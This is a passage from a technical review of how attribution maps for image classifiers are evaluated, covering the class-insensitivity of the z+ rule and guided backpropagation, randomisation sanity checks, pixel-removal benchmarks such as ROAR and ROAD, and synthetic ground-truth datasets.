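For a given image, the z+ rule divides relevance at each layer according to a fixed table of shares. The chosen class determines only how the relevance starts out at the top. Suppose each layer has two units. The first upper unit passes 80% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 20% to the second, while the second upper unit passes on 40% and 60%. As a matrix, with one column for each upper unit, this is

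A = [0.8  0.4; 0.2  0.6].

Suppose all the relevance for "cat" starts at the first unit and all the relevance for "dog" starts at the second. If every layer has these shares, the relevance changes as follows.

| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) |
| 10 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.333) |

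Each layer multiplies the gap between the two vectors by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so after ten layers almost none of it is left. The product of the matrices approaches a matrix whose two columns are both (2/3, 1/3). This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, so it produces a multiple of (2/3, 1/3) at the bottom whatever relevance enters at the top. A class with twice the score gets a map with values twice as large, but this difference disappears when software rescales the map.

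Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide range of non-negative matrices. Each new column is a combination of the earlier columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone that they span, and the cone narrows with every layer. The theorem covers an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit with no zero columns and no two perpendicular columns. Perpendicular columns would belong to two units that share no inputs, so their relevance would not mix.

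Real networks have a limited number of layers, so it matters how quickly the columns of the matrix product converge. In simulations with random non-negative matrices of the same sizes as in VGG-16, the columns became identical to within computer precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow this convergence because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions. With 1 by 1 filters, relevance never moves between positions, so the columns converge separately at each position.

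To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors, propagated them downwards, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For the z+ rule, the median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. With vectors this closely aligned, the last layer, which separates the classes, can change the map's scale or sign but hardly its shape.

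### Which methods keep the class?

The theorem doesn't cover PatternAttribution, because a weight multiplied by its pattern can be negative. Sixt and colleagues instead measured how strongly each layer's matrix favours a single direction, using the ratio of its largest singular value to its second largest. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in perpendicular directions. The ratio was much larger for PatternAttribution's matrices than for the plain weights. Random relevance vectors also aligned with each other exponentially, though more slowly than under the z+ rule. These measurements used one set of patterns for VGG-16, so patterns from other training images might behave differently.

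Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation because it also drops negative values during the backward pass. The values it drops depend on the class, so no single table of shares applies to every class. Its class insensitivity in trained networks is also an empirical result.

LRP-0 does not collapse because its shares can be negative or larger than 1. If the two columns in the example were (2, −1) and (−1, 2), each layer would triple the gap between "cat" and "dog" instead of shrinking it. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 is also equal to gradient × input, and the ordinary gradient did not collapse. Integrated Gradients averages ordinary gradients, so it does not collapse for the same reason.

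Negative shares alone don't prevent collapse, though. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has them and still collapsed on both ImageNet networks. With α = 5 and β = 4, it collapsed less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

DeepLIFT provides the clearest evidence of what prevents collapse. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other when relevance passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this exchange, the method collapsed.

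| Method | Does the map's shape depend on the later layers? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | Less and less with depth | Proof for an endless chain, plus measurements |
| PatternAttribution | Hardly | Measurements with one set of patterns |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly | Measurements, plus a proof for random networks |
| LRP-0 | Yes | Equivalence to gradient × input, plus measurements |
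| DeepLIFT | Yes | Measurements with and without the exchange |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Use of ordinary gradients |

### What mixing the LRP rules repairs

Sixt and colleagues also tested a combination like the one Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers.

On VGG-16, this restored part of the missing information. Relevance no longer collapses in the three fully connected layers, so the class can affect which regions of the map are bright, and the map changes when the weights are randomized. Relevance still starts to collapse once it enters the convolutional layers, so the later layers can brighten or dim a region but can't change which details stand out within it. If a combined map highlights the cat rather than the dog, the class can be the reason, but the whiskers within that region may look the same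 for any class.

The repair did not work on ResNet-50. That network has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step before it weights every position in the last convolutional layer equally. The last convolutional layers also work on a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters can mix relevance across most of the image.

Contrastive LRP computes a z+ map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, rescales both, and subtracts the second from the first. The result is more specific to the class, but it relies on small differences between two nearly identical maps.

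The weakness may not matter for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features predict the disease and the scan contains no competing object. A map that depends mostly on early layers could still be useful there.

### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the parameter randomisation test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped invent LRP, which ranks poorly on that test, but their arguments can be checked independently.

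Two unrelated maps have almost no covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore score almost perfectly on the test, although its maps would be worthless. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM, and they prove similar results for rank correlation and squared distance. Since gradients resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, the test can't separate how much a gradient map responds to the weights from how noisy it is.

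They also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random, because if the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can make that pixel affect the output. They kept the lower layers of VGG-16 unchanged and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still left the surface of a lake unmarked.

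Strongly active regions also tend to remain important. Suppose 100 inputs to a unit are ten times as active as another 100, and all the weights are random with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. This bound comes from a theorem about a single unit, but the maps of whole networks showed the same tendency.

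Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a completely different map would have been wrong. The relevance that flowed through the skip connection hardly changed, and neither did the map as a whole.

Finally, they compared the ranking with a test on trained networks. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average attribution one by one. Blurring the regions picked by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the network's confidence substantially more than blurring those picked by the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. So the methods that look worst under randomisation can be better at finding the regions that affect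 the network's confidence.

Maps that are insensitive to class could also produce this result. Blurring the edges of the only large object in a photograph is likely to hurt the correct prediction, and a map can highlight those edges without any information about the class. Photographs with two objects would make a more revealing test, because a map would need class information to highlight the correct one.

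The other arguments also do not refute the main finding of Sixt and colleagues. Noise can explain why some methods have a low SSIM, but not why the z+ maps for two classes have an SSIM near 1. Shared lower layers make some similarity reasonable, but the class comparison used trained networks in which no layer was random, and random relevance vectors also ended up pointing in the same direction. Binder and colleagues agree that maps should respond to the weights. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between two methods that both respond.

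### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes Smooth MPRT, a revision of the model parameter randomisation test. To reduce the influence of noise, it averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that strongly active features from trained lower layers don't survive.

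On ImageNet, averaging made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation or the z+ rule, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging more than 50 copies changed the results little. Noise that averaging can remove therefore seems to account for only about a tenth of the gap.

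Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between pairs of maps. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

If 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over the two bins, it becomes 0.69, and the score is about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect a rise because a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be less informative. The measure is quick and keeps the signs, but a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If the attribution moved from the dog to the lawn but the mix of values stayed the same, the score would be 0.

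The choice of task also affects the test's result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

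This result fits with the other evidence if the networks learned to ignore the irrelevant object in their early layers, which do affect guided backpropagation maps. The result shows that the method can distinguish networks trained for different tasks, but not that it can distinguish two classes within one network.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that the maps from DeepLIFT and from all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified changed when they randomised the network's weights. They warn that some of their other results depended on how they did the randomisation.

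### Maps that align with the image

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a more recent explanation that covers both guided backpropagation and the z+ rule. Both methods drop negative terms during the backward pass. The remaining terms come from weights that point roughly in the same direction as the input to each layer, so the map comes to resemble the image. Zheng et al. measure this alignment as the cosine between the map and the image.

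They extend the image-recovery theory from normally distributed weights to any random weights that favour no direction, and from guided backpropagation to related rules. Under the z+ rule, the map resembles the image less closely than their theorem suggests. Keeping only positive weights adds the same constant to every pixel of the map, so with normally distributed weights, the map is a faint copy of the image on a flat background before the final multiplication by the pixel values.

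In VGG-16, alignment with the image rose steadily as Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary backward rule with a modified one in more layers, starting from the top. It was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. On this account, randomising the upper layers leaves the map unchanged because random weights also produce alignment with the image.

Zheng and colleagues present two experiments against the earlier explanations. In the first, they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them. In one fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The maps changed much more than under randomisation, which they take as evidence against the collapse to rank one. But this result doesn't contradict the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, because the theorem excludes columns of zeros and perpendicular columns, and deleting nearly all the weights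 is likely to produce both.

In the second experiment, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the 10% most active units in a layer or the 10% least active ones that were still on. The two maps differed when they started from the lower layers but were the same from the higher layers. They conclude that the maps' stability doesn't come from strong activations. For the z+ rule, a collapse to rank one would also make the higher-layer maps the same, because the starting point would no longer matter.

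One proposal is to read these maps as a picture of the information the network uses, rather than as scores for individual pixels. In a test of whether that information is sufficient, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 received its own guided backpropagation maps as input in place of images. When the evidence for the prediction stayed similar, the original prediction was more likely to be correct, so the maps may help to flag doubtful predictions. But since a random network also produces a map that resembles the image, this resemblance alone can't show what a trained network uses.

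### What the test can decide

The parameter randomisation test can show that a map doesn't depend on part of a network, if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions and the randomisation changes the network's output. Passing the test proves little, because random noise also passes. A lower similarity between the maps before and after randomisation also doesn't make one method better than another.

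Users can run a simpler check, without random weights, by computing maps for two unrelated classes on the same image, preferably one that contains both objects, and rescaling them to the same total. If the maps match, the method can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and layer-wise relevance propagation with the z+ rule in every layer fail this check on typical photographs. Their maps may still show which edges and textures pass through the early layers.

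The failure probably also explains part of the z+ rule's stability under noise, because the rule's maps leave out the layers that decide between the classes. Dombrowski and colleagues measured that stability on a small CIFAR-10 network, and Sixt and colleagues found the collapse in a small CIFAR-10 network too.

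## Do the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction?

An attribution map can respond to every weight in a network and still highlight pixels that don't matter to the prediction. Researchers check for this by changing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the prediction changes, or by building images in which they know which pixels matter. Both approaches can rank attribution methods, but the rankings often contradict each other.

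### Removing pixels in order

The most common test is the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and checks how quickly the class score falls.

Which method orders the pixels better can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In the small network at (2, 1), the score is 2.5. Setting x2 to 0 (black) lowers it to 0.5, while setting x1 to 0 lowers it only to 1, so the better order starts with x2. Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 start with x2, but the z+ rule starts with x1. If removed pixels are set to 1 (grey) instead, replacing x2 changes nothing and replacing x1 lowers the score to 2, so the z+ rule has the better order.

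Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) compared all four methods on VGG-16 in *Restricting the Flow*. They divided each ImageNet validation photograph into square tiles, ranked the tiles by total attribution, and replaced them one at a time with a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked. They also repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked, because a replaced tile can disrupt the network even where the original held nothing important. Each method's score is the area between the two curves of class probability as tiles are replaced, so a random order scores 0.

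They also used 11,849 photographs in which a box around the object covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains n pixels, the box score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it.

| Method | 8 × 8 tiles | 14 × 14 tiles | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Gradient, with signs | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.276 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.326 | 0.362 | 0.393 |
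| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| LRP with the z+ rule | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |

The four methods score similarly, and their ranking depends on tile size. Of the four, the z+ rule scores best on small tiles and guided backpropagation on large ones, but guided backpropagation scores worst on the boxes. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation beat Integrated Gradients on all three measures. Schulz and colleagues had no version of LRP or PatternAttribution that could handle that network's skip connections.

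Ignoring the gradient's signs made a far bigger difference than choosing among the four methods. Grad-CAM also beat all four on the tiles despite its very coarse map, so the test seems to depend mostly on finding the right region. That would explain why three methods that barely respond to the chosen class do well here, even though they look worst when researchers randomise the weights. Schulz and colleagues' own method, which adds noise inside the network to measure how much information each region supplies, scored highest, at about 0.58 on the tiles, but they had tuned its settings on that test.

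Ranking tests ignore the size of the attributions. To test the sizes, Schulz and colleagues blacked out random sets of pixels and correlated the total attribution removed with the fall in the class score. Every method's correlation was below about 0.1 with single pixels, and the correlations rose to about 0.3 with 8 by 8 tiles. A map's values therefore predict little about how much the class score will fall when an arbitrary part of the image is removed.

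### Retraining on the damaged images

Removing pixels can also lower the score because the altered image looks unnatural. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with 90% of their pixels missing reached 63.5%, so most of the first drop came from the images looking unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

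Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network for every test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.

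They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all the useless features, 75% of the total, and started removing the informative ones.

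The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after retraining, averaged over five runs. The Sobel filter is a simple edge detector that uses no information from the network.

| Pixels removed first | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Sobel filter | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
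| Guided backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Integrated Gradients, squared and averaged | 70.8% | 58.3% | 29.4% |
| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged | 69.7% | 52.2% | 15.5% |

In Hooker and colleagues' figures, the three basic methods did worse than random removal at every level, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better at 10%. They write that all three did worse at every level. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Neither experiment included LRP or PatternAttribution.

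Part of this poor result comes from Hooker and colleagues ranking pixels by their signed values, which left the pixels with the strongest evidence against the class in the image longest. When they squared the attributions before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random. The last two rows of the table show results from also averaging the squared maps over 15 noisy copies of the image. Removing the pixels these averaged maps ranked highest tended to remove whole objects.

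Retraining also changes what the test measures. The accuracy now shows how much a new network can learn about the class from the remaining pixels, and no longer describes the network that the map was meant to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises a breed of dog by its face alone, although the coat identifies it equally well. A correct map highlights the face. Once the faces are removed, the new network learns to use the coat, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct map scores poorly.

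Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. They acknowledge that if accuracy doesn't fall, it can mean either that the pixels were useless or that other pixels carried the same information. The finding that Integrated Gradients is "no better than random" is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it sounds.

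### Holes that give away the class

Hooker and colleagues also tested the methods on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. With guided backpropagation, retrained networks were more accurate when 90% of the pixels were removed (59.8%) than when half were removed (55.5%). This seems impossible, because the pixels that remain at 90% are a subset of those that remain at 50%, so their values can't contain more information.

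The shape of the holes left by removed pixels likely distorts the results. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. A new network trained on the altered images can use the hole's position to predict the side, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

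To measure the leak, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record the positions of the missing pixels but no colours. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

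I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the class information the mask adds once x′ is known. If every missing pixel has the same grey value, anyone can reconstruct the mask from x′, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask contributes to the left side.

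Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), disguises the removed pixels. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves a system of equations to find all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the pattern left by the averaging.

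This made the rankings much more consistent. Rong and colleagues compared eight variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. When they replaced the removed pixels with grey and retrained the model, the ranking from removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking from removing the least important first. The new filling raised this correlation to 0.61. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first.

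ROAD therefore skips the retraining, so its results again describe the original network. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Integrated Gradients was among the better variants, while plain guided backpropagation did badly in both orders of removal. The two methods ranked the other way round in Schulz and colleagues' tile test, though that test used a different dataset and network.

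ROAD doesn't remove every bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of randomly removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither method uses any information about a network. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in from the surrounding ones, but a large rectangle can hide the whole bird.

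Blurring a map makes the holes left by removing its highlighted pixels more compact, which can improve its score without adding information about the model. When Song and colleagues blurred maps from a range of methods, average accuracy fell (a better score) in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between unblurred maps under ROAR. A speckled map from Integrated Gradients is therefore at a disadvantage even if it highlights the right pixels.

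Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the model can score better on ROAR than a correct map. Suppose the label equals the first of two pixels and the second pixel is random. If a faulty network relies on the second pixel, a correct map highlights it, but a network retrained without that pixel can still read the label from the first. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a perfect score, whatever the original network uses. They recommend reporting each map's roughness alongside its ROAR score.

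### Images with known answers

With artificial images, researchers can decide in advance which pixels matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* pairs computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects with questions such as what colour the large cube is. The correct pixels are those of the object the question is about. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes and about 140,000 questions. It measures the share of a map's total attribution that lies on the relevant objects and the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on them.

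The comparison of ten methods focuses on those that need only the image and the trained network, such as Integrated Gradients, LRP and guided backpropagation. PatternAttribution also needs training images, so it falls outside this group.

The designers argue that an ordinary classifier detects the same features in a photograph whichever class the user selects, and only the last layer combines them differently. If so, maps for two classes should look similar. In CLEVR-XAI, the question changes activations inside the network, so the map should move to a different object. But changing the question is a different test from changing the class, because the z+ rule divides relevance according to the activations. Its map can change with the question and still look the same for the answers "red" and "blue".

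We can also know the right object without knowing what the network used. To find the only large cube, for instance, a network may have to check that the other objects aren't large cubes.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead measures importance on the network itself, using computer-generated birds with removable parts. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Some of the 50,000 training images show birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is familiar to the network. For those images, every species that fits the remaining parts counts as correct. One of the paper's tests correlates the total attribution on each part with how much the score falls when that part is removed.

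This design solves the problem of unfamiliar images without retraining for every map. But it doesn't account for interactions between parts, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one may hardly change the score, so both would look unimportant.

A test that needs less computation arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and checks whether the map for one class stays within that class's square. It can expose maps that don't depend on the class, but Hesse and colleagues point out that a network trained on single photographs was not trained on such grids.

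*XAI-TRIS* (2023) compares sixteen methods on simple shapes with noisy backgrounds. In the basic version, a T-shaped block appears near the top left for one class and an L-shaped block near the bottom right for the other. Some backgrounds are smoothed noise, so the noise just outside a shape correlates with the noise underneath it. A network can use the pixels outside the shape to subtract the noise underneath, and pixels that help in this way are called suppressors. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for running such benchmarks, reports that attribution methods tend to highlight suppressors and score worse as a result.

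A map that scores low on XAI-TRIS doesn't necessarily misrepresent the network, because the benchmark counts highlighted suppressors as errors even if the network relies on them. FunnyBirds could count a suppressor as important if removing it lowered the network's score for the class. The two benchmarks can therefore rank the same methods differently. The disagreement over PatternAttribution is also about whether suppressors should count as important.

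### Nine measures, several winners

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares fifteen attribution methods on three photograph datasets, using nine measures and two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2. It includes Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation but not LRP or PatternAttribution.

The table shows five of the measures. Guided backpropagation and the deconvolution network need ReLUs, so their figures come from ResNet-50 alone. The Integrated Gradients figures are averages over both networks. Comparisons between the two pairs of columns are therefore rough.

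| Measure | Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | Guided backpropagation | Deconvolution network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.090 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.277 | 0.458 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Correlation of attribution with drop in output (higher is better) | 0.024 | 0.207 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Highest-ranked pixel lies on the object (higher is better) | 0.709 | 0.851 | 0.837 | 0.785 |
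| Similarity of maps for two classes (lower is better) | 0.612 | 0.400 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

Guided backpropagation scores better than Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on deletion and on finding the object, but worse on the other three measures. Guided backpropagation's maps follow outlines. Deleting an object's outlines probably ruins the picture quickly, while inserting only the outlines doesn't restore it. A good deletion score can mean little, because the deconvolution network scored better on deletion than guided backpropagation even though the deconvolution network's maps for two classes were practically identical.

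The largest improvement came from changing the baseline. Kavak and Wachinger replaced the black image with random noise and averaged the maps from 16 such baselines, which takes 16 times as many gradient computations. This version ranked first among the fifteen methods on seven of the nine measures. A single noise baseline, which takes no more computation than a black one, still cut the deletion score to 0.127.

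Some of this gain may come from how the deletion and insertion tests work. The noise averages to a medium grey, and the tests replace missing pixels with the dataset's average colour, so the baseline and the tests represent missing pixels similarly. But the method also got better at finding the object and distinguishing classes, and those measures don't replace any pixels.

A comparison by Kavak and Wachinger gives little support to the recent idea of running Integrated Gradients along curved paths produced by an image-generating model. They replaced each curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints. With one generator, the straight line did better than the curved path in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13.

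The maps also disagree with each other just as often. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates methods across many settings so that the ranking doesn't depend on any single setting. This protects against an unlucky choice of dataset or network, but it doesn't help a user who needs one particular measure.

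### The same output by another route

A map that scores well on insertion may not show how the network reached its original prediction. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) wrote a program that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion score. It scored higher than every other method they tested, but its maps were scattered fragments, and it could even get the target prediction from an all-black image.

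They suspected that the partly masked photographs reached the right class through features that the intact photograph hadn't relied on. To check, they looked at the channels in the network's last block before the classifier, each of which holds the responses of one filter:

1. Show the network the intact photograph and switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most.
2. Repeat until the probability has fallen below half of its original value.
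3. Run the insertion test again with these channels switched off, and divide the new score by the old one.

The program's maps kept 79% to 82% of their insertion score without these channels. Some of the score would normally remain, since the intact photograph can keep almost half of its probability without them. But keeping about 80% suggests that much of the score came through other channels.

Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking any step of the search that would move an activation further from its value for the intact photograph. The resulting maps depended on the original channels again, but their insertion scores were lower.

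This experiment shows that a removal or insertion test can't determine from the classifier's output alone whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction. It doesn't show that the four methods' maps have the same flaw, because none of the methods searches for a high insertion score.

### Can a map reveal a faulty network?

Many people use attribution maps to check networks for faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo (2020) tested whether the maps reveal several kinds of fault. They could reveal that a network relied on a misleading background, but they did not reliably identify training images with wrong labels. As expected from the randomisation tests, methods that modify backpropagation also failed to show that a network's upper layers had been reset to random values.

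In an experiment, human participants also failed to identify the defective models from the attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions. A reader can therefore miss signs of a defect that are present in a map.

The success with backgrounds is also limited because the researchers knew which background to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) finds that explanations often help people confirm a misleading signal they already suspect but are poor at revealing one that nobody expects. Someone who suspects that a dog classifier relies on lawns can check whether its maps highlight the grass, but without that suspicion they may dismiss the highlighted grass as noise.
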